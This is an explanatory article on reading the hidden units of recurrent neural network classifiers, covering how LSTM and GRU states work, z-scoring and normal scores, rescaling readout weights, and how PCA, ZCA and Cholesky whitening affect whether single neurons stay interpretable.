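# Reading the hidden units of a recurrent classifier after whitening: are single neurons interpretable?

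## What a recurrent classifier stores, and what it means to read one unit

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence, such as the words of a review or the characters of a file, one item at a time and carries a list of numbers, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. Each number in the hidden state is called a unit, or neuron. In a classifier, a final linear layer called the readout turns the hidden state at the end of the sequence into one score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. Typical tasks are sorting film reviews into positive and negative, or sorting customers' requests by what they are asking for.

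A recurrent classifier's hidden state holds whatever the network retains of the words it has already processed, so it is the natural place to study how the network classifies. The most direct method is to take the units one by one and ask what each represents, but it isn't obvious that this should work. Modern RNNs have hundreds of units, yet *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) describes classifiers for N classes as needing to track only N − 1 quantities. With two classes, positive and negative, that is a single number, the balance of the evidence so far. The network could store that number in one unit or spread it across all of them, since training rewards correct labels however the number is stored. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) start from a similar point about language models in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that concepts need not line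 up with single neurons, but go on to argue that some neuron-based descriptions of these models are still readable.

### From a film review to a label

The simplest RNN, often called "vanilla", computes its new hidden state like this:

h_t = tanh(W_x x_t + W_h h_(t−1) + b)

Here x_t is a vector that stands for the word at step t, and h_(t−1) is the hidden state left over from the step before. W_x and W_h are tables of weights that training sets, and b is a constant offset. The function tanh squeezes each entry, separately, into the range between −1 and 1. The same weights apply at every step, and the starting state h_0 is usually all zeros. After the last word, at step T, the readout computes

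s = W_o h_T + c

with one score in s for each class, W_o another table of weights and c another offset. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, define a recogniser in much these terms: a rule for updating the state, plus a function from the final state to yes or no. Such a network can be tiny. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of small trained models that the Alignment Research Center published in January 2026, includes a recurrent classifier with two hidden units and ten weights in all. (It uses max(0, ·) in place of tanh.)

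With only two units, we can follow a review through the classifier by hand. This example uses invented weights and the review "slow but wonderful". Each word is represented by one number: −1 for "slow", 0 for "but" and 2 for "wonderful". A word adds 0.5 times its number to unit 1 and −0.4 times its number to unit 2. Each unit also keeps 0.8 of its own previous value and adds −0.2 times the other unit's previous value. The offsets are zero. With two classes, only the difference between their scores matters, so we can use a single score, twice unit 1 minus twice unit 2, and classify the review as positive if that score is above zero.

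| After the word | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Score | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow | −0.46 | 0.38 | −1.68 | 16% |
| but | −0.42 | 0.38 | −1.59 | 17% |
| wonderful | 0.53 | −0.39 | 1.85 | 86% |

At the first step, unit 1 is tanh(−0.5), or −0.46. The word "but" contributes nothing, so the state only moves slightly toward zero. At "wonderful", unit 1 receives 1.0 from the word and −0.41 from the previous state. Its new value is tanh(0.59), or 0.53, and the predicted label is positive.

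Real networks have far more units and learn their own weights, but their hidden states move in a broadly similar way. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained several kinds of RNN on film and Yelp reviews. Words like "amazing" and words like "horrible" pushed the hidden state in opposite directions, while neutral words barely moved it.

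The label depends only on the last row of such a table, but anyone inspecting a unit usually wants its whole column over many texts, which adds up to a lot of data. Sellam, Lin and colleagues (2018) calculate in *DeepBase*, a paper on software for this kind of inspection, that a network with 128 units reading 6.2 million characters produces 3.1 gigabytes of unit values.

### Which vector to read in an LSTM or a GRU

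The vanilla update rewrites the entire state at every step, which makes it hard to retain information from a hundred words back. Two popular designs add gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at each step and uses as multipliers.

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, carries two vectors instead of one. The first is the cell state c, and the second is the hidden output h:

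c_t = f_t ∘ c_(t−1) + i_t ∘ g_t

h_t = o_t ∘ tanh(c_t)

The symbol ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. The forget gate f sets how much of the old cell value is kept, the input gate i sets how much of the new candidate g is added, and the output gate o sets how much of the cell is passed to h. With f at 1 and i at 0, a cell keeps its value indefinitely. If both are 1, the cell adds the candidate to its old value, and because no squashing function bounds c, the total can keep growing throughout the sequence. Weiss and colleagues showed this in practice by training a ten-unit LSTM to recognise strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, which it did by using the cell state to count.

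The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, has only one vector. Its new state is a weighted average of the old state and a candidate that has been through tanh, so its values stay between −1 and 1, and the GRU that Weiss and colleagues trained on the same strings had no clear counting unit. (A small trap for anyone comparing papers: Weiss and colleagues write the GRU so that a gate near 1 means "keep the old value", while Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, write it so that a gate near 1 means "replace it".)

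A claim about "unit 12" of an LSTM is incomplete until it specifies whether the unit belongs to the cell state c or the hidden state h, because the two can look quite different. Suppose a cell has counted to 3 in one text and to 5 in another. The difference is clear in c, but after tanh the values are 0.995 and 0.9999, which would look the same on most plots. Or suppose a cell holds a steady 2 while its output gate sits at 0.05. Then h is about 0.05, and someone looking only at h would conclude that the unit was idle. However, the readout receives only h, so a value in c has no effect on the label until the output gate lets it through. In their well-known pictures of LSTM cells, Karpathy and colleagues coloured the text by tanh(c), which squeezes the cell value but leaves out the output gate. Some LSTM variants omit the tanh when computing h, so h has no fixed bounds either.

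Differences of scale like these are one reason to whiten the values before comparing units. In the looser sense of the word, used by the `whiten` function in SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, whitening just divides each unit's values by their standard deviation. *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation* (Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer, 2015) defines it more strictly as a linear transformation that also removes the correlations between units, so each new coordinate generally combines several old ones.

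### Three claims in the word "interpretable"

Sellam and colleagues suggest that if a unit is active only for positive product reviews, it may detect positive sentiment. Many people would call such a unit interpretable, but they could mean any of three things, each of which needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim about a unit is that a person can look at its values over some text and describe when it is active. Sellam and colleagues tried this on an LSTM that completes database queries, plotting four of its 500 units along the start of one query. One unit seemed to dip at spaces, and another seemed to switch on inside the words "FROM" and "table". They called these observations guesses, which seems right, because a person will find some coincidental patterns in a string that short.

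A stronger claim is that the description predicts the unit's values on inputs nobody looked at while writing it. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) test this claim in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They treat a description as a set of strings, and the description holds if the neuron's value is above zero for every string in the set and for no others. A "days of the week" description fails if the neuron responds to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday", or if it also responds to words unrelated to days. They tested 300 descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, choosing ones that had scored well on an earlier measure. When a description implied that the neuron would be active, it was active 64% of the time, and the descriptions covered only half of the cases in which the neurons were active.

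A description could score well and still be that unreliable because the earlier measure used ten text samples per neuron, five where the neuron was most active and five drawn at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but is described as "the years 2000 and 2001". The five strongest samples all contain "2000", so they fit the description. The mistake shows up only if one of the random samples contains "2001". If one sample in a thousand does, the chance of that is about half a percent, so the description will nearly always get full marks despite being wrong about half of what it covers.

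The same test can be used on an RNN classifier with one adjustment, though those percentages may not hold because GPT-2 XL is not recurrent. A tanh unit ranges from −1 to 1, and zero doesn't obviously mean "off", so a description has to state what high and low values mean and which value separates them.

The strongest claim about a unit is that the network uses it as described. Huang and colleagues distinguish information a neuron merely encodes from information the model uses, and separating the two requires intervening on the neuron. In their example, the model completes "The year after Y is" with the next year. They replace one neuron's value with the value it takes for a different Y and check whether the answer changes to match. For the GPT-4 descriptions, they found no evidence that it did.

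A cruder and more common way to interfere is ablation, which means fixing a unit at a constant value and seeing what the network loses. In the two-unit network above, unit 1 easily passes the first two tests: it is low after bad words and high after good ones. Fixing it at zero throughout "slow but wonderful" lowers the probability of "positive" from 86% to 74%, but the label stays the same. Fixing unit 2 instead lowers the probability to 77%. Fixing both units brings the score to zero and the probability to 50%. The network therefore uses unit 1 but can reach the same label without it. Someone who checked only whether the label flipped would wrongly conclude that unit 1 played no part.

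### Information in many units at once

That toy network keeps its evidence in two places. In a distributed code, the same evidence is spread over many more units, so thinly that no single unit shows it clearly. Suppose a classifier has 100 units, and each is on average a fifth of a standard deviation higher after positive reviews than after negative ones. If the units vary independently and follow bell curves, the best cut-off on any one unit labels about 54% of reviews correctly, which is hardly better than guessing. The best cut-off on the sum of all 100 labels about 84% correctly. Someone examining the units one at a time would probably dismiss them all and miss the information they hold together.

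Ablation can hint at which situation a network is in. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019), a study of how an LSTM tracks whether a subject is singular or plural, distinguishes local, sparse and distributed storage by the fraction of units that carry the information. If a small set of units carries it, removing them should sharply reduce accuracy. It is harder to infer the type of storage when removing one unit changes little, because the unit may be irrelevant or others may hold the same information, as in the toy network.

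To find out whether information about some property is present anywhere in the hidden state, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the property from that state. *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure* (2017) gives the example of training a probe to predict, at each word, the length of the sentence so far. The probe will do equally well whether one unit acts as a counter or many units hold the count together. Probes are therefore good at detecting distributed codes but poor at settling whether single units are readable. The 2017 paper kept its probes linear on the grounds that a probe should read information out rather than do complicated computation of its own. Even a linear probe shows only that the information is available, not that the network uses it.

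Some units, unlike those in a thin distributed code, are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several things that seem unrelated. For example, a unit in a review classifier might rise at sarcasm and also at any mention of a film's running time. A description that mentioned only sarcasm could be right every time it predicted a high value and still miss half of the times the unit was high. Whether the things are unrelated is also the observer's judgement. Reviewers who complain about the running time may often be sarcastic, and the unit may track a single thing that nobody has named.

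## Putting every hidden unit on the same scale

To say that a unit rises at sarcasm, we need some idea of what counts as high for that unit, which raw values don't provide. Over a review, one unit may range from −0.9 to 0.9 while another ranges from 0.02 to 0.08. A plot that uses one colour scale for both will show the second as a strip of almost uniform colour. A shared threshold causes a similar problem. *LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) describes a visual tool in which the user marks a phrase and sets one activation threshold, and the tool selects units accordingly. With the threshold at 0.3, the tool would never select the second unit, even if that unit rose only at the marked phrase.

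The usual fix is to convert each value to a z-score by subtracting the unit's mean and dividing by the unit's standard deviation. Most of the decisions that affect the result are about which values to include in the mean.

### Recording the states

The means and standard deviations should come from running the network on sequences it did not train on, because it may have memorised some of its training examples and may reach more extreme states on them than on new text. Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured how units respond to words on their test set, but said that the training set could also be used. Once computed, the means and standard deviations should stay fixed, because recomputing them for every new batch would give the same hidden value a different z-score depending on the other texts in the batch.

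The software has to store the hidden state after every item. MathWorks' *Visualize Activations of LSTM Network* gives a short example in which a loop feeds an LSTM one time step at a time and saves the layer's output. It then plots the first ten units as a heatmap, without rescaling them. Repeating the loop over many sequences gives an array with one entry for each sequence, step and unit.

Some of those entries don't come from real words. Software usually processes sequences in batches of equal length, so it fills out the short ones with dummy items called padding. A 20-word review in a batch 100 steps long has 80 steps of padding. Depending on the software, the stored states at those steps are zeros, copies of the last real state, or whatever the network computed from the dummy item. Suppose a unit has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1 on real words, and half of its stored values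 are padding zeros. The mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation rises to 0.26. A value of 0.3 then gets a z-score of +0.19, although it is two standard deviations below the unit's mean on real words.

The padding therefore has to be removed, except when analyzing the final step of a classifier that was trained on padded reviews and takes its readout from the state after the padding. That state determines the label, so the analysis should use it.

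### What "high" is compared with

The widest pool includes every real step of every sequence. It is useful for following a unit along a text, since the same mean and standard deviation apply throughout, but long sequences contribute far more values than short ones. If 90 reviews have 20 words each and 10 have 300, the ten long ones supply 3,000 of the 4,800 values. A pool of last steps has one value per sequence and matches what the readout normally receives, so it is better for questions about the label. Another option is to standardise each step separately, comparing a unit's value at the tenth word only with its values at the tenth word of other reviews.

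These pools give similar means and standard deviations for a unit that behaves the same way throughout a sequence, but very different ones for a unit that drifts. In an invented example with 40-word reviews, a unit's average rises by 0.02 with each word, from 0.02 at the first to 0.80 at the last, and its standard deviation around that average is 0.05 at every step. Pooled over all steps, its mean is 0.41 and its standard deviation is 0.24.

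| Raw value | z-score, all steps | z-score, same step | z-score, last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 at word 10 | −0.47 | +2.0 | −10.0 |
| 0.70 at word 40 | +1.23 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

At word 10, the unit is slightly low against the full pool, but only because word 10 is early; it is unusually high compared with other reviews at the same point. At word 40, it is above the average for the full pool but below the average for that point. Both pools are valid. The full pool keeps the effect of position, while pooling each step separately shows how this particular review has affected the unit.

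Standardising each step separately removes information about position. A unit that only counted words would have the same value in every review at a given step, so its standard deviation there would be zero and its z-score undefined. An analyst could easily discard such a unit even though it is readable. Late steps are also a problem because few reviews are long enough to reach them. With ten values from a roughly normal distribution, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about a quarter, and with five values no z-score can exceed 2, however extreme the value.

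A unit's range can shift with the subject's state as well as with position. *Spatio-temporal Dynamics of Intrinsic Networks in Functional Magnetic Imaging Data Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) describes a network, not a classifier, fitted to brain scans of people passing between waking and sleep. Several hidden units stayed near −1 or 1 while the person was awake, then moved toward zero and varied less as sleep set in. If each unit were scaled by one mean and standard deviation for the whole recording, its fluctuations during sleep would nearly vanish from a plot. Scaling the sleeping periods by their own mean and standard deviation would magnify those fluctuations to the size of the waking ones.

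The mix of classes in the pool also affects the z-scores. Suppose a unit ends at 1 after every positive review and at −1 after every negative one. If the pool has equal numbers of each, the z-scores are 1 and −1. If 90% of the reviews are positive, the mean is 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.6, and the z-scores become 0.33 and −3. The unit now looks like it responds strongly to negative reviews and barely to positive ones, although the network hasn't changed. Using equal numbers from each class avoids this.

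Another option is to reduce each sequence to a single number before rescaling. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) uses a unit's maximum activation over the sequence. This works well for a feature that occurs once in a long text, but because it only captures high values, it would miss a feature that a tanh unit signals by dropping to −1.

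### What a z-score leaves alone

With the pool settled, the formula for each unit is

z = (h − μ) / σ

where h is the raw value, μ the unit's mean over the pool and σ its standard deviation. Afterwards every unit has mean zero and standard deviation one over the pool. The shape of its distribution stays the same. If the raw values formed two clumps, or had a long tail on one side, the z-scores do too. Correlations between units also survive, unlike in the stricter kind of whitening.

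Normal scores go further and force each unit into a bell curve. The method sorts a unit's n values, keeps only their ranks, and replaces the value of rank r with a quantile of the standard normal distribution. Blom's formula, a common choice, uses the quantile at (r − 3/8) / (n + 1/4). The difference is easy to see on a saturated tanh unit, one that spends its time close to −1 or 1:

| Raw value | z-score | Normal score |
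|---|---|---|
| −0.98 | −1.23 | −1.18 |
| −0.97 | −1.22 | −0.50 |
| 0.96 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 0.98 | 0.83 | 1.18 |

In the z-scores, the two groups are about 2 apart and the values within each group are 0.01 apart. In the normal scores, the gap between the raw values −0.97 and 0.96 is only 0.50, which is smaller than the 0.68 gap between 0.97 and 0.98. The normal scores therefore make the unit look as if it varies smoothly, when its raw values switch between two levels.

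*Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020) reports switches like this in networks with 20 recurrent units. One network was trained on Tomita 3, a standard grammar problem on strings of two symbols, and had four active units whose output was completely binary. Another, trained to add numbers in base 4, had six. For such units, the gap between the two values is the most informative part of the data. Normal scores seem a poor default for reading units, though they are still useful where only the order of the values matters or where a few huge values would otherwise dominate.

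Z-scoring also leaves the order of values within a unit unchanged, so it has little effect on some methods of interpretation. Ming and colleagues explain a unit by listing the words that change it most, on average, when the network reads them. If a word changes the raw value by Δh, it changes the z-score by Δh/σ. As long as a single σ covers all steps, every word's change is divided by the same number, so the unit's list stays the same. Comparisons across units can change, however. Suppose unit A has a standard deviation of 0.5 and unit B has one of 0.1, and "terrible" moves A by 0.2 and B by 0.1. Unit A responds more in raw terms, but the word moves A by only 0.4 standard deviations and B by 1.

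Z-scoring also moves the zero point. Ming and colleagues sum the positive and negative values in a group of units separately because, they argue, the two signs generally have different meanings. After z-scoring, a negative value means that the unit is below its own average, and the raw value may well be positive.

Some tutorials squash the values instead of standardising them. *Visualising LSTM Activations in Keras*, published in Towards Data Science, trains an LSTM on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* to generate text, then passes each output through a sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The author treats values near 1 as important and values near 0 as unimportant. But LSTM outputs lie between −1 and 1, so the results only run from 0.27 to 0.73, and a strongly negative output is coloured as unimportant even though it may affect the prediction as much as a positive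 one. A unit that moves between 0.01 and 0.03 ends up between 0.5025 and 0.5075, a difference too small to see. The author looked through all 512 cells and found three with understandable patterns. Some of the others may have had patterns too faint for that colour scale, but finding out would require redoing the plots.

### Rescaling the readout weights to match

The readout multiplies raw values by weights, so anyone who plots z-scores next to the original weights is mixing two scales. Rearranging the formula gives h = μ + σz. If w is a unit's weight for some class, its contribution to that class's score is

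w h = (w σ) z + w μ

The weight on a unit's z-score is the old weight w times the unit's standard deviation, and the constant wμ, where μ is the unit's mean, is added to the offset for that class. Suppose a unit has mean 0.1, standard deviation 0.5 and weight 2. A raw value of 0.6 contributes 1.2 to the score. Its z-score is 1, the new weight is 1 and the constant is 0.2, so the contribution is still 1.2. Applying this correction to every unit leaves all the class scores and labels unchanged.

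*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) gives the general version of this rule. If a matrix A transforms the hidden state, the readout matrix has to be multiplied by the inverse of A. For z-scores, A is diagonal, with an entry of 1/σ for each unit, so its inverse multiplies each unit's weights by σ.

Multiplying each readout weight by its unit's standard deviation can reverse which units seem to matter most. A unit with a weight of 20 looks ten times as influential as one with a weight of 2. But if their standard deviations are 0.01 and 0.5, the rescaled weights are 0.2 and 1.0, so a change of one standard deviation moves the score five times as far in the second unit as in the first. *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure* shows a GRU's activations with the output weights directly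 beneath them, in the same colours, so that a reader can roughly multiply the two by eye. If the activations were plotted as z-scores, this would work only if the weights were plotted as wσ.

If each step has its own mean and standard deviation, the readout correction must use those of the step the readout is applied to. Normal scores have no such correction, because generally no set of weights on them will reproduce the class scores. Also, wσ measures only a unit's direct effect on the label. A unit also feeds the other units at the next step, so it may matter a great deal even when its readout weight is close to zero.

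### Units that rescale badly

Standardising gives every unit the same spread, including units that hardly move. In the 20-unit networks above, 16 units stayed near zero on the grammar problem and 14 on addition. Suppose one of them has a mean of 0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.0005. A value of 0.002 then gets a z-score of +2 and looks as bright in a plot as a unit that really switches on. Someone who looks at enough of these plots will mistake some of the noise for meaningful activity.

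The simplest protection is to print σ and wσ beside each plot. Another option is to add a small constant to the variance before taking the square root. With a constant of 0.0001, the silent unit's rescaled values have a standard deviation of 0.05 instead of 1, while a unit with a raw standard deviation of 0.5 is barely affected. Michaud and colleagues instead skip any direction in the hidden state with a variance below 0.1, because normalising it would cause instability. That cut-off would be drastic for a tanh network, since it corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.32 and a tanh unit's standard deviation can't exceed 1, but their networks had hidden states with no fixed bounds.

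Z-scoring also erases differences in variance, which *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) warns may indicate a neuron's importance. In the paper's preliminary experiment on BERT and XLNet, two language models that are not recurrent, z-scoring changed how the neurons most useful for labelling parts of speech were distributed across layers. Without z-scoring, none of these neurons came from the embedding layer, which turns words into vectors.

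ReLU units, which use max(0, ·), pose another difficulty because many of their values are exactly zero. Zero means the unit is off, and subtracting the mean obscures this. If a unit is off 90% of the time and otherwise at 2, standardizing turns "off" into −0.33 and "on" into 3. For a unit that is off half the time and otherwise at 2, they become −1 and 1, so the same state has a different colour in each row of the plot. Dividing by σ without subtracting μ keeps zero at zero and is probably the better choice here. Normal scores do worse. If 90 of 100 values are zero and the software breaks ties by order of appearance, those identical zeros get scores from −2.50 to 1.25. Giving them all their average rank puts them at −0.13, which is at least consistent.

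Outliers cause the opposite problem from silent units, because scaling then shrinks the unit's other values. In an LSTM's unbounded cell state, a single long sequence can produce a very large value. If 99 values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, adding one value of 50 raises the standard deviation to 5.1, and scaling shrinks the other 99 to a fifth of their former spread. Using the median and the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the values) instead of the mean and standard deviation largely prevents this. But the outlier is worth inspecting first, because a unit that stays low for thousands of words and jumps at one rare phrase may be the most readable unit in the network.

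### Work that comes close to this procedure

No published study appears to have standardised an RNN classifier's hidden states and then assigned a meaning to each unit. Michaud and colleagues whiten the hidden states of RNNs, pooled across all the training data, but their networks perform algorithmic tasks such as adding binary numbers. They whiten the states only to make a later calculation more stable, and the next transformation undoes the whitening before anyone looks at the result.

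In *Multiway Multislice PHATE*, the nearest match, Xie, Kohler-Voinov and colleagues (2024) standardised every unit of two LSTM classifiers to draw how the units change during training. They computed each unit's z-scores over samples from the training set, separately for each step of the sequence and each epoch (one pass through the training data). They said they did this to remove differences that come only from each unit's constant offset. Each point in the picture is one unit at one step and one epoch, and points tend to lie close together if their z-scores are similar across the samples.

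Their smaller network had 20 units. It took macaque brain recordings as input, each 600 steps long with 65 features per step, and predicted in which of eight directions the monkey was reaching. Its validation accuracy was 74%, compared with about 12.5% for guessing. The units fell into groups of 12 and 8, according to how strongly each unit's responses differed between steps of the sequence. Xie and colleagues then built a separate network from each group. The network with the more time-sensitive units was substantially more accurate on both training and validation data. The other LSTM had 30 units and classified smartphone motion data into six activities, such as walking and sitting, with 84% validation accuracy. Many of its units became more time-sensitive as accuracy improved.

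This is decent evidence that standardised units can reveal a division of labour between groups. Xie and colleagues didn't try to say what any one unit responds to, and their picture loses some detail about individual units. For the 20-unit network, it preserved on average 62% of each unit's five nearest neighbours at the same step, compared with 44% for the best of the other methods they tried.

Their measure of similarity can also mislead someone reading the units, because it places two units that always move in opposite directions as far apart as possible, even though either one can be computed from the other. The squared distance between two units' z-scores over p samples is 2p(1 − r), where r is the correlation between the units, so the distance is largest when r = −1. The two units of the toy review classifier are nearly such a pair.

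## Whitening that mixes units, and what happens to the single neuron

Standardising the toy classifier's two units leaves them near mirror images of each other, so someone who has read one learns little from the other. Full whitening produces coordinates with equal spread and no correlation. But each new coordinate is generally a weighted sum of several old units, so it may no longer make sense to call it a neuron.

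### The definition, and the choice it leaves open

Let h be the hidden state, m the vector of unit means, and Σ the covariance matrix, which has each unit's variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of units elsewhere. Full whitening subtracts the means and multiplies by a matrix W:

z = W(h − m)

The covariance matrix of z is WΣWᵀ, where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. For z to be white, this has to equal the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If Σ has an inverse, the condition amounts to

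WᵀW = Σ⁻¹

Many different matrices satisfy it. Take any W that does, and let Q be an orthogonal matrix, meaning one that rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths, so that QᵀQ = I. Then

(QW)ᵀ(QW) = WᵀQᵀQW = WᵀW = Σ⁻¹

so QW whitens the states just as well as W. Whitened states have the same variance in every direction, like a round ball of points, and variances and correlations can't show which way a ball has been turned. Whitening alone therefore can't pick out meaningful axes. If the third whitened coordinate turns out to track sarcasm, that is thanks to whatever extra rule fixed the rotation, or to luck.

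### PCA and ZCA whitening

The two best-known rules start from the principal components. The first component is the direction in which the states vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. This gives Σ = UΛUᵀ, where the columns of U are these directions and the diagonal matrix Λ holds the variances along them, which are the eigenvalues of Σ.

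Multiplying h − m by Uᵀ gives the state's position along each component. These positions are uncorrelated but have unequal variances. PCA whitening divides each by the square root of its eigenvalue:

W = Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀ

ZCA whitening, short for zero-phase component analysis, does the same and then uses U to turn the result back towards the original axes:

W = U Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀ

In both cases WᵀW is UΛ⁻¹Uᵀ, which is Σ⁻¹, so both are valid.

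Kessy and colleagues worked out what each rule optimises. With d units, the average squared distance between the whitened state and the centred original is d, plus the sum of the units' variances, minus twice the sum of the covariances between each new coordinate and its corresponding unit. Only the last sum depends on W. ZCA whitening is the only choice that maximises it, so it changes the state least. PCA whitening instead makes the first coordinate covary as strongly as possible with all the units together, then the second, and so on.

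Both criteria depend on the units' raw scales, so a unit with a wide range has more influence. Kessy and colleagues recommend standardising before applying PCA or ZCA to the correlation matrix. That seems right for hidden units too, since their ranges can differ for reasons unrelated to meaning.

Suppose units 1 and 2 have standard deviations of 2 and 1, and their correlation is 0.6. In the state we want to read, unit 1 is one standard deviation above its mean and unit 2 is at its mean, so the z-scores are 1 and 0. The principal components of two positively correlated z-scores are their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. The variances along these components are 1.6 and 0.4, and the state's coordinate along each is 0.71. Dividing these coordinates by √1.6 and √0.4 gives PCA-whitened coordinates of 0.56 and 1.12. Rotating these back to the unit axes gives ZCA coordinates of 1.19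 and −0.40.

| Version | Coordinates of the state | Coordinate 1's correlation with units 1 and 2 | Coordinate 2's correlation with units 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z-scores only | 1, 0 | 1, 0.60 | 0.60, 1 |
| ZCA on z-scores | 1.19, −0.40 | 0.95, 0.32 | 0.32, 0.95 |
| PCA on z-scores | 0.56, 1.12 | 0.89, 0.89 | 0.45, −0.45 |
| PCA on raw values | 0.90, 0.87 | 0.99, 0.70 | 0.13, −0.72 |
| Cholesky | 1.25, 0 | 0.80, 0 | 0.60, 1 |

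All four whitened versions put the state 1.25 from the centre, because they differ only by a rotation or reflection. PCA on the raw values makes the first coordinate almost a copy of unit 1, because unit 1 has twice the spread. The signs of PCA axes are arbitrary, so another program might return −1.12 where this one returns 1.12, which would swap the axis's high and low ends.

### Is there still a "unit 2"?

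After PCA whitening, the coordinates no longer correspond to single neurons. The second coordinate in the example is the difference between the two units, so it's as closely related to unit 1 as to unit 2. Kessy and colleagues say that variables whitened for compression "bear no interpretable relation to the original data". That may be too strong for a classifier, where the first component could well be the balance of evidence, but that meaning would belong to the component and not to any single unit.

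After ZCA whitening, we can still talk about unit 2 if we're careful. A unit's squared correlations with the new coordinates add up to 1, so we can treat them as shares of its variance. Coordinate 2 holds 90% of unit 2's variance, and coordinate 1 holds the other 10%. Yet when unit 1 is one standard deviation above average and unit 2 is exactly average, coordinate 2 is −0.40. This is because unit 2 is typically 0.6 standard deviations above average when unit 1 is one above, so an average value is lower than expected. A negative ZCA value therefore means roughly that a unit is low given the values of the other units, not necessarily that it is below its own average.

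Cholesky whitening, in the last row of the table, orders the units and leaves only the last one unmixed, as a plain z-score. Each earlier coordinate is what remains of a unit after subtracting the part that can be predicted from the later units. This could help someone who wants to know what unit 1 adds to unit 2, but the answer depends on the order.

The 0.95 in the example also makes ZCA look better than it would with more than two units. Kessy and colleagues whitened the classic iris data, which has four measurements on each of 150 flowers. With ZCA on the standardised values, the correlations between each whitened variable and its original ranged from 0.68 to 0.96. With PCA, two of the four correlations were below 0.1.

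In a classifier, the overlap between units could be much greater. If a two-class network writes its balance of evidence into many units, those units will all correlate. Suppose 100 units each correlate at 0.6 with every other unit, and their average carries the evidence for the label. Each unit then correlates at 0.78 with that average, so almost any one of them is a fair guide to the label. After ZCA whitening, each coordinate still correlates at 0.70 with its own unit, but at only 0.10 with the average of the original units. The signal is now spread across all 100 coordinates, so no single one is a good guide to the label.

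The whitening loses no information, since multiplying by the inverse of W recovers the original values. But anyone who inspected this network coordinate by coordinate after whitening would probably conclude that it used a distributed code, when the whitening had created that code. ZCA whitening is useful for finding what is peculiar to a unit, but it's a bad starting point for testing whether the unit indicates the class.

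### Small directions that become large

PCA whitening would put the shared average from that example on its own axis, but at a reduced size. Before whitening, the standard deviation is 7.8 along the shared direction and 0.63 along each of the other 99 directions. Whitening sets them all to 1, which shrinks the evidence twelvefold relative to everything else.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale in the toy classifier. Suppose its two units have equal spreads and a correlation of −0.99. The variance of the z-scores is 1.99 along the difference between the units and 0.01 along their sum, so whitening multiplies the difference by 0.71 and the sum by 10. The score is twice unit 1 minus twice unit 2, so it depends only on the difference. On a plot of the whitened coordinates, one row would show the evidence and the other would show, just as brightly, small wobbles that have no direct effect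 on the label.

As with z-scores, it helps to add a small constant ε, here to every eigenvalue λ, and divide by √(λ + ε) instead of √λ. With ε = 0.1, the sum in the toy network has a standard deviation of 0.30 instead of 1, while the difference has one of 0.98. The result is no longer perfectly white, but that hardly matters for reading it. The choice of ε is important because it determines which directions count as noise, and a rare but meaningful signal can also have a small variance.

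Whitening also needs far more data than z-scoring. With 500 units and the final states of 300 reviews, at least 201 directions have no variance in the sample, so whitening would require dividing by zero. Kessy and colleagues advise a regularised estimate of the covariance matrix when there are more variables than observations. Even 1,000 reviews would give unreliable estimates. If the 500 units were actually independent with variance 1, the estimated eigenvalues would still run from about 0.09 to 2.9 by chance. Whitening would stretch the smallest direction by a factor of 3.4, and on new reviews that coordinate would have a standard deviation of 3.4 instead of 1. Pooling every step of every review gives more states, but neighbouring steps are so alike that they add less information than the same number of independent states would.

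Evening out the variances can help when the aim is to find new directions rather than read the original units. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) applies PCA whitening to the activations of language models before training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each state as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. The features became more interpretable, but the autoencoder reproduced the original states modestly less accurately.

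### Why the original units might be special

If a rotated state holds the same information, we need a reason to prefer the original axes. The readout doesn't provide one, because its weights can compensate for a rotation just as they compensate for the rescaling to z-scores. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) makes this point about a whole network without nonlinear functions, where a later layer can undo any rotation of an earlier one, so a single neuron could represent anything.

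The recurrent step is different because tanh acts on each unit separately. Take the values 2 and 0. Applying tanh gives 0.96 and 0, and rotating the result by 45 degrees gives 0.68 and 0.68. Rotating first gives 1.41 and 1.41, and tanh then turns both into 0.89. The two orders give different results, so the network does not treat all directions alike.

Gates are another reason an LSTM might store separate facts in separate cells. Suppose one cell holds whether the subject is plural and another holds whether a quotation is open. The network can keep the first fact and erase the second by setting the first cell's forget gate to 1 and the second's to 0. If the two facts were instead stored as the sum and difference of the cells' values, no setting of those two gates would erase one fact and leave the other intact.

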